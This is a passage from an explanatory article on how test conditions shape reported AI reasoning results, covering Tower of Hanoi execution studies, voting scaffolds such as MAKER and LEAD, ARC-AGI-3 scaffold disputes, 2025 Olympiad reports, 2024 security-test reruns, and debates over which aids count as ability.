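A score of 75% at 127 moves then implies about 29% at 255, which is closer to Apple's result but still too high. The formula fitted most of the data from eight repetitive tasks and three reasoning models, but it failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The good fit is only indirect evidence for their explanation, because other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

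### A task that comes with its plan

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. The model then receives words from the dictionary, which serve as the plan. It only has to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −40 and "river" is 7, the totals are 12, −28 and −21.

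When models received one word per turn and had to answer immediately, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. By the horizon formula, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn, so it got worse over successive turns.

One reason was the growing length of the text. Another was what the researchers call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when the text already contains its earlier ones. To show this, they replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a carried-over error didn't count twice. Accuracy fell as the share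 of errors in the history rose.

The larger models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a history with no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. This is likely because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a list full of mistakes.

Qwen3 models that could reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have directed them more toward correct answers than plausible ones. The models also didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their chains of thought. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt also reduced the effect in models without reasoning.

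The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list for which each model got the right total at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | Fewer than 4 |

No model that had to answer at once completed more than six steps. Most of the difference between R1 and its standard counterpart, V3, comes from the chain of thought and the training to use it. GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step.

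These horizons don't apply directly to the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order, or in several groups, whereas each move of a disk depends on all the moves before it. But the experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has the complete plan and can do each step almost perfectly.

### One call per move, with voting

In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, inside a scaffold called MAKER. Each move works as follows:

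1. The software sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. It also discards any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
4. The software collects more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. That answer becomes the starting point for the next move.

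The strategy has two rules. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. These rules solve the puzzle for any even number of disks.

A short argument gives the chance that voting picks the right answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins by a lead of k, it has m + k votes against m, and that exact sequence of votes has probability p^(m+k) × (1 − p)^m. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image vote, which has probability p^m × (1 − p)^(m+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever m is. Every way for the right answer to win has such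 a mirror image, so:

P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A perfect run needs the right answer to win at all s steps:

P(perfect run) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table applies this to 1,048,575 steps with 99% accuracy per vote.

| Lead required | Odds that the right answer wins a step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99 to 1 | Practically zero |
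| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 99% |

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three votes would result in slightly more than one expected error in the whole run, and requiring one more vote would make errors about 99 times rarer. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than that, with an error rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 when its replies weren't too long, so a lead of three was enough.

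The formula assumes that votes are independent and that every step is equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues tested the first assumption by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. The second assumption isn't quite true. One step of the full run needed 18 votes because GPT-4.1 mini kept reading the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk when the top disk was actually disk 2, so it proposed moving disk 13.

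MAKER's scaffold and prompt supplied the strategy, divided the task into single moves, kept the position from one move to the next, filtered out suspicious replies and chose among the rest. The model applied two rules to one position at a time and wrote down the result. No program checked whether each move was correct, so MAKER had no full external verifier, although the check on the disks caught some errors. There is a separate dispute about whether such a solution is the model's own.

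Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test execution alone. They say it is the strategy language models most often suggest when asked. In a preliminary experiment, they also let models decide how to divide a problem. With enough votes, this system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy.

### Where voting fails

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a step and always makes the same mistake otherwise. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten, it wins less than 2% of the time.

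In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who work at the Swiss university EPFL and at Apple, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. They gave models a winning strategy and asked for one move and the new board in each call. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step, so voting works well there. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each color, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps.

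The models usually chose the right move on these hard steps but then wrote the new board incorrectly. When a checker joined a long row of the same color, o4-mini tended to write one red checker too few, and GPT-5.2 one blue checker too many. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so the puzzle itself isn't the only cause. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they didn't test this.

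Their solution, called LEAD, asks for more than one move when the model's first answers differ. The model writes the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made and counts the remaining predictions for the current move as votes. This works because a step can be easier to get right in the middle of a sequence than at the beginning. On one step with 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there and almost every time when it started two moves earlier.

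The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | Checkers of each color | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

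With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each color but never solved it with 15. The smaller puzzle has fewer moves, so the number of moves matters less here than whether the puzzle contains a step that the model consistently gets wrong. LEAD also uses more tokens than voting. To produce the 195 moves for 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting.

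Pushkin and Abbé present this as a possible limit of MAKER, but they tested its voting without its filter for suspicious replies, and the filter might have changed the result. MAKER rejects a position with a missing disk, and a similar check would reject a board with a missing checker, which was o4-mini's typical error. For this puzzle, that check would take less computation than LEAD, though it wouldn't catch a wrong board that has the right number of checkers.

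### Letting the model run code

Opus and Lawsen had tested code on a textbook exercise. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, first released in February 2026, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio tested code on randomly generated formulas, which models can't have memorized. Each formula turns a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1.

Each formula is a list of terms. A term is active if its own switch in the row is 1 and three particular positions, out of 12, also contain a 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are active. The model receives the first terms of the formula and 32 new examples, and has to find which of the 220 possible sets of three positions the next term uses.

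A solver can find the answer by working out the known terms for each example and removing their effect from the output. What remains shows whether the new term is active. The three positions are the ones that contain a 1 in every example where the new term is active. The method is simple, but with 255 known terms, about half of them active in each example, it takes roughly 4,000 checks.

The table gives the number of correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort.

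| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Writing a program might help a model even if the program is never run, for example by making the model think more carefully or giving it a chance to revise. Koplow and colleagues tested this on two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models. After a model solved one step with code, they left its successful program in the prompt, switched off code execution and asked for the next step, allowing up to three revisions. Both models scored below 0.5%, about what guessing would achieve. The improvement therefore depended on a computer running the program.

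This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model can have a method but be unable to carry it out without running code. The prompt gave the known terms and the examples but no method, so Sol and Opus had to find one, and with code they nearly always did. But the task isn't one of Apple's puzzles, and nearly any person would also fail to do thousands of checks without a computer.

### Newer models under the original conditions

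The closest repeat of Apple's test on newer models is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026). They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and River Crossing. A program accepted only solutions that were valid throughout. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as the puzzles got larger, often by more than 50%. Longer chains of thought didn't reliably help.

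Utsho and colleagues reason that a model with a real method should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, so they take the abrupt drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But on the Tower of Hanoi, a solver with a real method can also drop abruptly, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A solver that understood the method perfectly and made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. Their results show that newer models still fail once puzzles get large enough, but so would any solver that sometimes makes mistakes.

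### Was the problem planning or execution?

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested failed at carrying out the plan, citing the many correct moves they made before going wrong. Later results on the Tower of Hanoi mostly support this. The table sorts those results by whether the prompt included a strategy and how much the model had to write at a time.

| Strategy in the prompt? | Whole solution in one answer | One or a few moves per call |
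|---|---|---|
| None reported | Apple's models failed at about eight disks | Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about eight disks, and Claude and DeepSeek V3.1 earlier |
| Yes | Apple's models failed at about the same size | GPT-4.1 mini, with voting, solved 20 disks |

Neither supplying a strategy nor dividing the task was enough on its own, but a small model succeeded with both, plus voting. The studies' findings on whether moving one disk at a time helps are compatible because the test conditions differed. Su and colleagues showed the model its whole history and did not report giving it a strategy, while Meyerson and colleagues showed the model only the last move and told it how to choose the next one. Testing one model under all four combinations of history and strategy would show how much each condition contributes.

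The strategies also differed. Apple's program outline described the whole solution in terms of smaller stacks, while MAKER's two rules give the next move from any position. Without such rules, a model has to do some planning to find the next move from an unfamiliar position, so some of the failures may have been failures of planning. Even with a strategy in the prompt, o4-mini's errors on the Tower of Hanoi mostly came from choosing the wrong move. In Checkers Jumping, it mostly chose correctly but failed to update the board.

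In River Crossing, the models had trouble finding a plan that satisfied the rules, and mistakes in carrying out a plan are a poor explanation for their failures. Claude typically went wrong after about four crossings, but a solver with 99% accuracy per step would get through four steps 96% of the time. Similarly, Gemini could repeat a simple pattern for nearly 200 crossings but struggled when five pairs had to share three seats.

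## How much of a score comes from the software and budget around the model?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small video games without instructions. With a different scaffold (the software around the model), it scored 70.3%, about ten points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. There were similar disputes over the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and over security tests in 2024, and in each, much of the difference came from the scaffold, the number of attempts, or the rule for choosing which attempt to count.

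### Games without instructions

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model took with a human baseline. To score 100%, a model must finish every level in no more actions than the baseline, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that it solved 70% of the games.

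The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken, counting only the players who completed that level. This helps explain why ARC Prize can report that humans can solve all the games, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

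Anyone can play the public games. Official scores come from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize shows only to the models it tests. The public games are harder, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

In the standard setup, every company's models use the same minimal interface. A model can select notes to carry forward, but ARC Prize's testing policy rules out code execution and web search by default. Each score comes from a single run.

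### What the adapted setup changed

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the standard setup, under which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but the software also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

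OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives these figures for both settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

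ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of official scoring to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize tested it both without those settings and in an adapted setup that keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

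| Effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The adapted setup only let Astra keep more of its earlier observations and reasoning, without giving it any rules, hints or tools for running code. The extra retained context raised its score by about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort.

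Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard setup and almost none in the adapted one. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard setup with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the software keeps, but this is a guess. The difference may also be chance, since each score comes from one run.

In the standard setup, the run at medium effort cost almost twice as much as the one at maximum effort, possibly because a model that understands a game poorly takes more actions. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more. If the cap stopped other models' runs early, their scores reflect a smaller budget.

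### Two setups, two rankings

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models through the same simple interface, and the adapted setup to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. It now reports both results and labels them separately. It also says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the scores for newer models:

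| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores. That list's scores for Astra and Argon match their results in the adapted setup, so Fable's is probably from an adapted setup too. For the standard setup, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable in November. The difference from 81.2% may come from a different run or effort setting, and Fable is ahead of Astra either way.

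The claims "Astra is better than Fable at ARC-AGI-3" and "Fable is better than Astra" are compatible because each is true in a different setup. In the adapted setup, both models score so close to the maximum that the results hardly distinguish them. The standard setup does distinguish them, but its scores partly reflect how well each model keeps notes for itself.

Using the same software for every model can still lower some scores more than others. The standard setup lowered Argon's score by about 48 points, Astra's by 30 and Fable's by perhaps 17. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to have that reasoning available later, so a setup that deletes it puts them at a disadvantage. ARC Prize's comparison is still fair in the sense that it gives no developer special treatment, but it is a poor guide to how well a model will do in a product that keeps the reasoning.

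OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That score should be labelled "adapted setup, high effort". It is the best of six results, though the other five were nearly as good.

Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the progress between the two models, because the setup also changed. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the model too little credit ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Astra needed the adapted setup to reach 99.9%, but Sol, an older model, scored only 38.3% with the same two memory settings, although it was playing the harder public games.

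### More software and second attempts

Zeng and colleagues went well beyond restoring a model's memory. They built a scaffold called Schema, in which a model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the standard setup, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%.

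These scores also depend on a selection rule. Sol played every game once, then used a higher effort setting to replay the games on which it had scored below 80. The researchers kept the higher score for each game. In the other test, Opus 4.8 played first, and Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus had scored poorly.

Rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the higher result raises a model's average score even if the model doesn't get any better. Suppose a model scores 100 on a game in half of its runs and 60 in the other half, for an average of 80. If a tester reruns each 60-point game once and keeps the higher result, the model scores 100 three-quarters of the time and 60 the rest of the time, for an average of 90.

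But the rule can't explain most of Schema's improvement. The higher of two scores is never more than their sum, so keeping it can at most double the average, from 13.33% to about 27%. The rest must have come from the scaffold, which may have suited the public games particularly well because its designers could study them.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much cheaper system that did well in ARC Prize's 2026 contest. It used an open Qwen model that wrote scripts and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours, using one graphics processor and no internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, but it had no such software, so the higher score doesn't show that the Qwen model is better. Frieder also used further training in one of the selected entries,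 so the software may not account for the whole result.

ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that let it run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. The foundation describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

To compare two ARC-AGI-3 scores, a reader needs to know the set of games, the setup, the effort setting, the cost limit, and whether anyone reran games or picked the best result.

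### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students. They get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth up to seven points. In 2025, students needed 19 of the 42 points for a bronze medal and 35 for a gold.

Within a few days of the contest in July 2025, there were four well-known reports on how language models did:

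- MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, found that no publicly available model reached bronze. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 31%, or about 13 points.
- OpenAI reported 35 points for an unreleased experimental model.
- Google DeepMind reported 35 points for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think.
- Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported solutions to five of the six problems from the same public model that MathArena had tested.

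The conditions were quite different:

| Report | Attempts and selection | Who graded |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena | The model wrote 32 drafts and chose one by comparing them in pairs. MathArena repeated this four times per problem and averaged the scores | Experienced human judges |
| OpenAI | Contest time limits, with no tools or internet. OpenAI published little about how the system arrived at its final answers | Three former medalists chosen by OpenAI |
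| Google DeepMind | Contest time limits, with several lines of reasoning explored in parallel. The model also had a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
| Huang and Yang | The model repeatedly checked and revised a solution until it passed five checks | Huang and Yang |

The two companies' results don't contradict MathArena's, because they are about different models. The two results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are also compatible, although they look more like a conflict. MathArena tested the model by having it choose among finished drafts. Huang and Yang had it criticize a draft, list the errors and repair them. This resembles back-prompting, except that the model, rather than an outside program, did the checking.

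Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the difference. MathArena already allowed 32 drafts per answer, and Gemini still averaged only 31%. Either the drafts rarely included a correct proof, or the model failed to select one when they did. Revision can help with the first problem, and stricter checking with the second.

But the two scores also measure different things. MathArena averaged over repeated trials, while Huang and Yang showed that their procedure could produce a solution to each of five problems. A procedure that usually fails can still succeed once if it runs often enough, so judging its reliability also requires knowing the number of failed runs.

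Huang and Yang's first version also included hints for two problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. They argued that such hints only save time, because a system could try each standard method in turn, and they later reported solving both problems without the hints. Their argument is reasonable for a short list of methods, but trying every method takes more runs, and something then has to pick out the run that worked.

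### Tao's argument about the contest format

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medalist, had warned about such comparisons in a series of posts on July 19, 2025. He argued that what an AI tool can do varies enormously with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results, but that people are tempted to treat AI's ability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within its reach or not.

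Tao asked readers to imagine changing the rules for a team of students at the Olympiad. The organizers could give them days for each problem instead of hours, or let them use textbooks, computers and the internet. The team leader could rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, let the six students work together, or give them hints when they got stuck. The leader could submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The same students might miss bronze under the usual rules and win gold under some of these changes.

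Nobody would say that such students had suddenly become better mathematicians. Tao concluded that people should be careful about comparing AI results with each other or with contestants' results unless the tests were controlled. He declined to comment on results whose methods had not been disclosed in advance.

His point about withdrawing is easy to overlook because it concerns results that never appear. If ten companies tried the problems and only the successful ones announced their results, every announcement could be accurate and the public would still get too favorable an impression. Google DeepMind's arrangement with the Olympiad's coordinators meant that the company didn't grade its own work, but companies can still hide failures unless they disclose their attempts in advance.

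Tao's argument implies that a medal alone is an incomplete description of a result. To make scores comparable, developers would also need to report the time or computing budget, any hints, the number of attempts including failures, who chose the final answer, and who graded it. The gold-level scores could still be correct and impressive, because more time and help can't get a correct proof out of a system that is unable to produce one.

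AI mathematics has since gone far beyond this contest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 2025 scores now matter mainly as an example of how test conditions affect results.

### Security tests in 2024

The same question had come up a year earlier in computer security, where underestimating a model's abilities can make people less careful than they should be. In April 2024, Meta researchers released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes finding and triggering memory errors in small programs. They reported weak results and concluded that models needed more work to become proficient.

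In June 2024, Google's security team Project Zero published *Project Naptime*, which argued that the tests had underestimated the models. The team reran the tests, giving the models room to reason in writing, specialized tools, automatic checks of whether an attempt had worked, and up to 20 attempts. The table gives the best scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Kind of test | Reported by Meta | Reported by Project Zero |
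|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The first result is a twentyfold increase and the second is about threefold, so "up to twentyfold" describes only the larger one. A ratio looks most dramatic when the starting score is close to zero, but going from 0.05 to 1.00, or from passing one test in twenty to passing all of them, is still a very large improvement.

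Meta tested models that had to answer without tools or feedback, while Project Zero tested models inside its scaffold, and both sets of scores were right for those conditions. The two claims are compatible as long as Meta's is limited to the conditions it tested. Meta's low scores don't support the broader claim that these models could do little in this area, because a security researcher or an attacker would be unlikely to limit a model to one answer without tools.

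Counting the best of many attempts is also easier to defend when the task is to trigger an error in a program than in a mathematics contest. Software can check whether each attempt triggered the error, so someone with 20 attempts can find the one that worked. A contestant in the Olympiad hands in one solution and can't check it against the official grading first.

The number of attempts still has to appear beside the score. A success rate for one attempt shows how often a user can expect the model to be right the first time, while a rate for 20 attempts shows how often a user willing to try that many times could get a correct answer. Someone assessing the risk from a model needs the 20-attempt rate, along with the tools the model used and the cost of all 20 attempts.

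## Which aids may a model use and still count as having the ability?

Most claims in these disputes are compatible once both sides state their test conditions. The remaining disagreement is mainly about three aids: a written chain of thought, a tool that runs code, and a checker that rejects wrong answers. Two people can agree on how many block-stacking problems GPT-4 solved with a checker's help and still disagree about whether it could plan.

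### Apple's case against tools

In the appendix to their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues explain why they didn't let models use code on the puzzles. They wanted to find out whether a model understands a problem, explores possible solutions and carries out logical steps. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so reproducing one would have shown little about a model's reasoning.

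Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam that requires integration by hand. A student might complain that software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see what the student understands. The researchers also cite the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers seem fluent to people outside the room, although the person inside doesn't understand them. The researchers conclude that a system can likewise use tools well without understanding the problem.

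A student who types an integral into software during a calculus exam doesn't show that they know calculus, because the software contains the method. But the models that wrote a program for the Tower of Hanoi had to supply the method themselves. They were like a student who writes an integration program during the exam. Most teachers would be impressed by that, unless they suspected that the student had memorized the program.

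The exam also relies on what teachers know about people. A student who understands integration can usually do a short integral by hand, so failing to do one suggests a lack of understanding. Nobody has shown that the same is true of language models. Even for people, failure becomes weaker evidence of this as the work gets longer, and an exam that required 255 steps without a mistake would mostly measure how careful the student is.

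The Chinese room doesn't support Apple's choice of test. The person in the room follows written rules by hand, much as Apple asked models to do when it put the solution method in the prompt. If the thought experiment shows that someone can use a tool without understanding, it also shows that they can carry out steps by hand without understanding.

Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Later results count against this argument, because they show that a model can fail at a long calculation and still write a program that does it. On Koplow and colleagues' largest random formulas, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always failed without code but nearly always succeeded with it.

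The Apple team accepts that tools become valuable when no program for a problem is known and the model has to develop one. The random formulas nearly meet that condition. A ready-made program for that exact task probably didn't exist, although the method is fairly simple.

### The case for paper and programs

The opposite view is that a model can use aids and still have the ability, because we judge people this way. We say that an accountant can prepare a tax return and an engineer can work out the load on a bridge, although both use paper and a computer. We also say that a child who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper can multiply. On this view, a chain of thought is the easiest aid to accept, because the model writes all of it.

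The argument for allowing code is that a correct program is better evidence of understanding than a correct list of moves, because a program can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks and a list solves it for only one. On this view, a model that worked out the program must have understood the general method.

The weakness of this argument is that a model may have remembered the program instead of working it out. A tester can check this by changing a rule. Suppose that disks may only move between neighboring pegs. Moving n disks from the first peg to the third then takes 3^n − 1 moves instead of 2^n − 1. The textbook program breaks the new rule, because it moves the largest disk straight from the first peg to the third. A model that understands the program should be able to adapt it. (This variant is also well known, so a tester would do better to invent a new one.)

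Some tools do exactly what the test is meant to measure. Using a calculator doesn't show that a person knows how to multiply. Kambhampati and colleagues mention systems in which a language model only translates a problem into a formal language and passes it to a conventional solver. Such a system may plan very well, but the solver does the planning.

It therefore matters whether a tool carries out the model's method or supplies its own. The difference isn't always clear-cut. Software that runs code mostly carries out the method the model has written. But many programming languages include a sorting function, and a model that uses it to alphabetize a list has supplied hardly any of the method.

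Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, statistical models that help to state the disagreement precisely. These models treat ability as a list of separate skills, each of which a test-taker either has or lacks, and specify which skills each question requires. The question 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Anyone else answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

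Listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi requires at least two skills, knowing a method and keeping track of the disks for hundreds of moves. Devising a new program to solve the puzzle is evidence of the first skill but not of the second. The two sides could agree on which skills a model has and still disagree about whether "reasoning" means the first or both.

### Who deserves credit when a checker helps?

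Kambhampati and colleagues credit a plan's correctness to the verifier that guarantees it, and credit the model only with proposing candidate plans. They add that a verifier can take a lot of work to build. A simulator can replace it, but someone has to write the simulator too.

This division is sensible, but it gives the model more credit than the phrase "LLMs can't plan" suggests. Suppose a plan has six steps with four options at each, and only one of the 4,096 possible plans works. Fifteen different random guesses would include the right plan about 0.4% of the time, and a perfect checker would then identify it. A model that included the right plan in its 15 guesses 40% of the time would have done most of the narrowing itself, even if it couldn't tell which guess was right.

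A random guesser with the same checker and the same number of attempts is a useful baseline for a model that uses a checker. How much of the model's success is due to the checker also depends on how much the checker's reports reveal about the right answer.

The strict view is still right that a model lacks something if it needs a checker. When GPT-4 checked its own graph colorings, it rejected nearly all the correct ones, so those would have been of little use to someone with no other way to check them.

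### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of an English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". This is only a failure of performance, because the speaker knows the right form, whereas an English speaker who can't understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

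The distinction between having an ability and showing it has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. In experiments, they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect unsupported objects to fall.

Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, which allow for obstacles like a baby's clumsy hands. One way is to give a machine human limits. Researchers can alter a picture of a cat so that image-recognition programs label it a dog, often through changes that people can't see. But when the programs received the picture through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people.

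Another way to compare people and machines fairly is to give people the machine's limits. When people had to label meaningless patterns from a fixed list, as some programs do, they agreed more often than chance would predict with the programs' seemingly bizarre labels, such as "crossword puzzle". A third way is to give people and machines tasks that suit each of them, much as researchers reward rats with water and adults with money.

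Firestone's examples come mostly from image recognition, but the advice applies easily to language models. If a model has to answer an arithmetic question at once, people should have to work it out in their heads. If the model can run code or gets error reports from a checker, people should have the same help. Matching the conditions makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't settle which aids are compatible with having the ability, because people and models might both succeed only with help.

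### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024, since revised) that researchers apply this distinction unevenly. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds really has the ability, but seldom ask whether something else got in the way when a model fails. Millière and Rathkopf call this neglect auxiliary oversight. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything.

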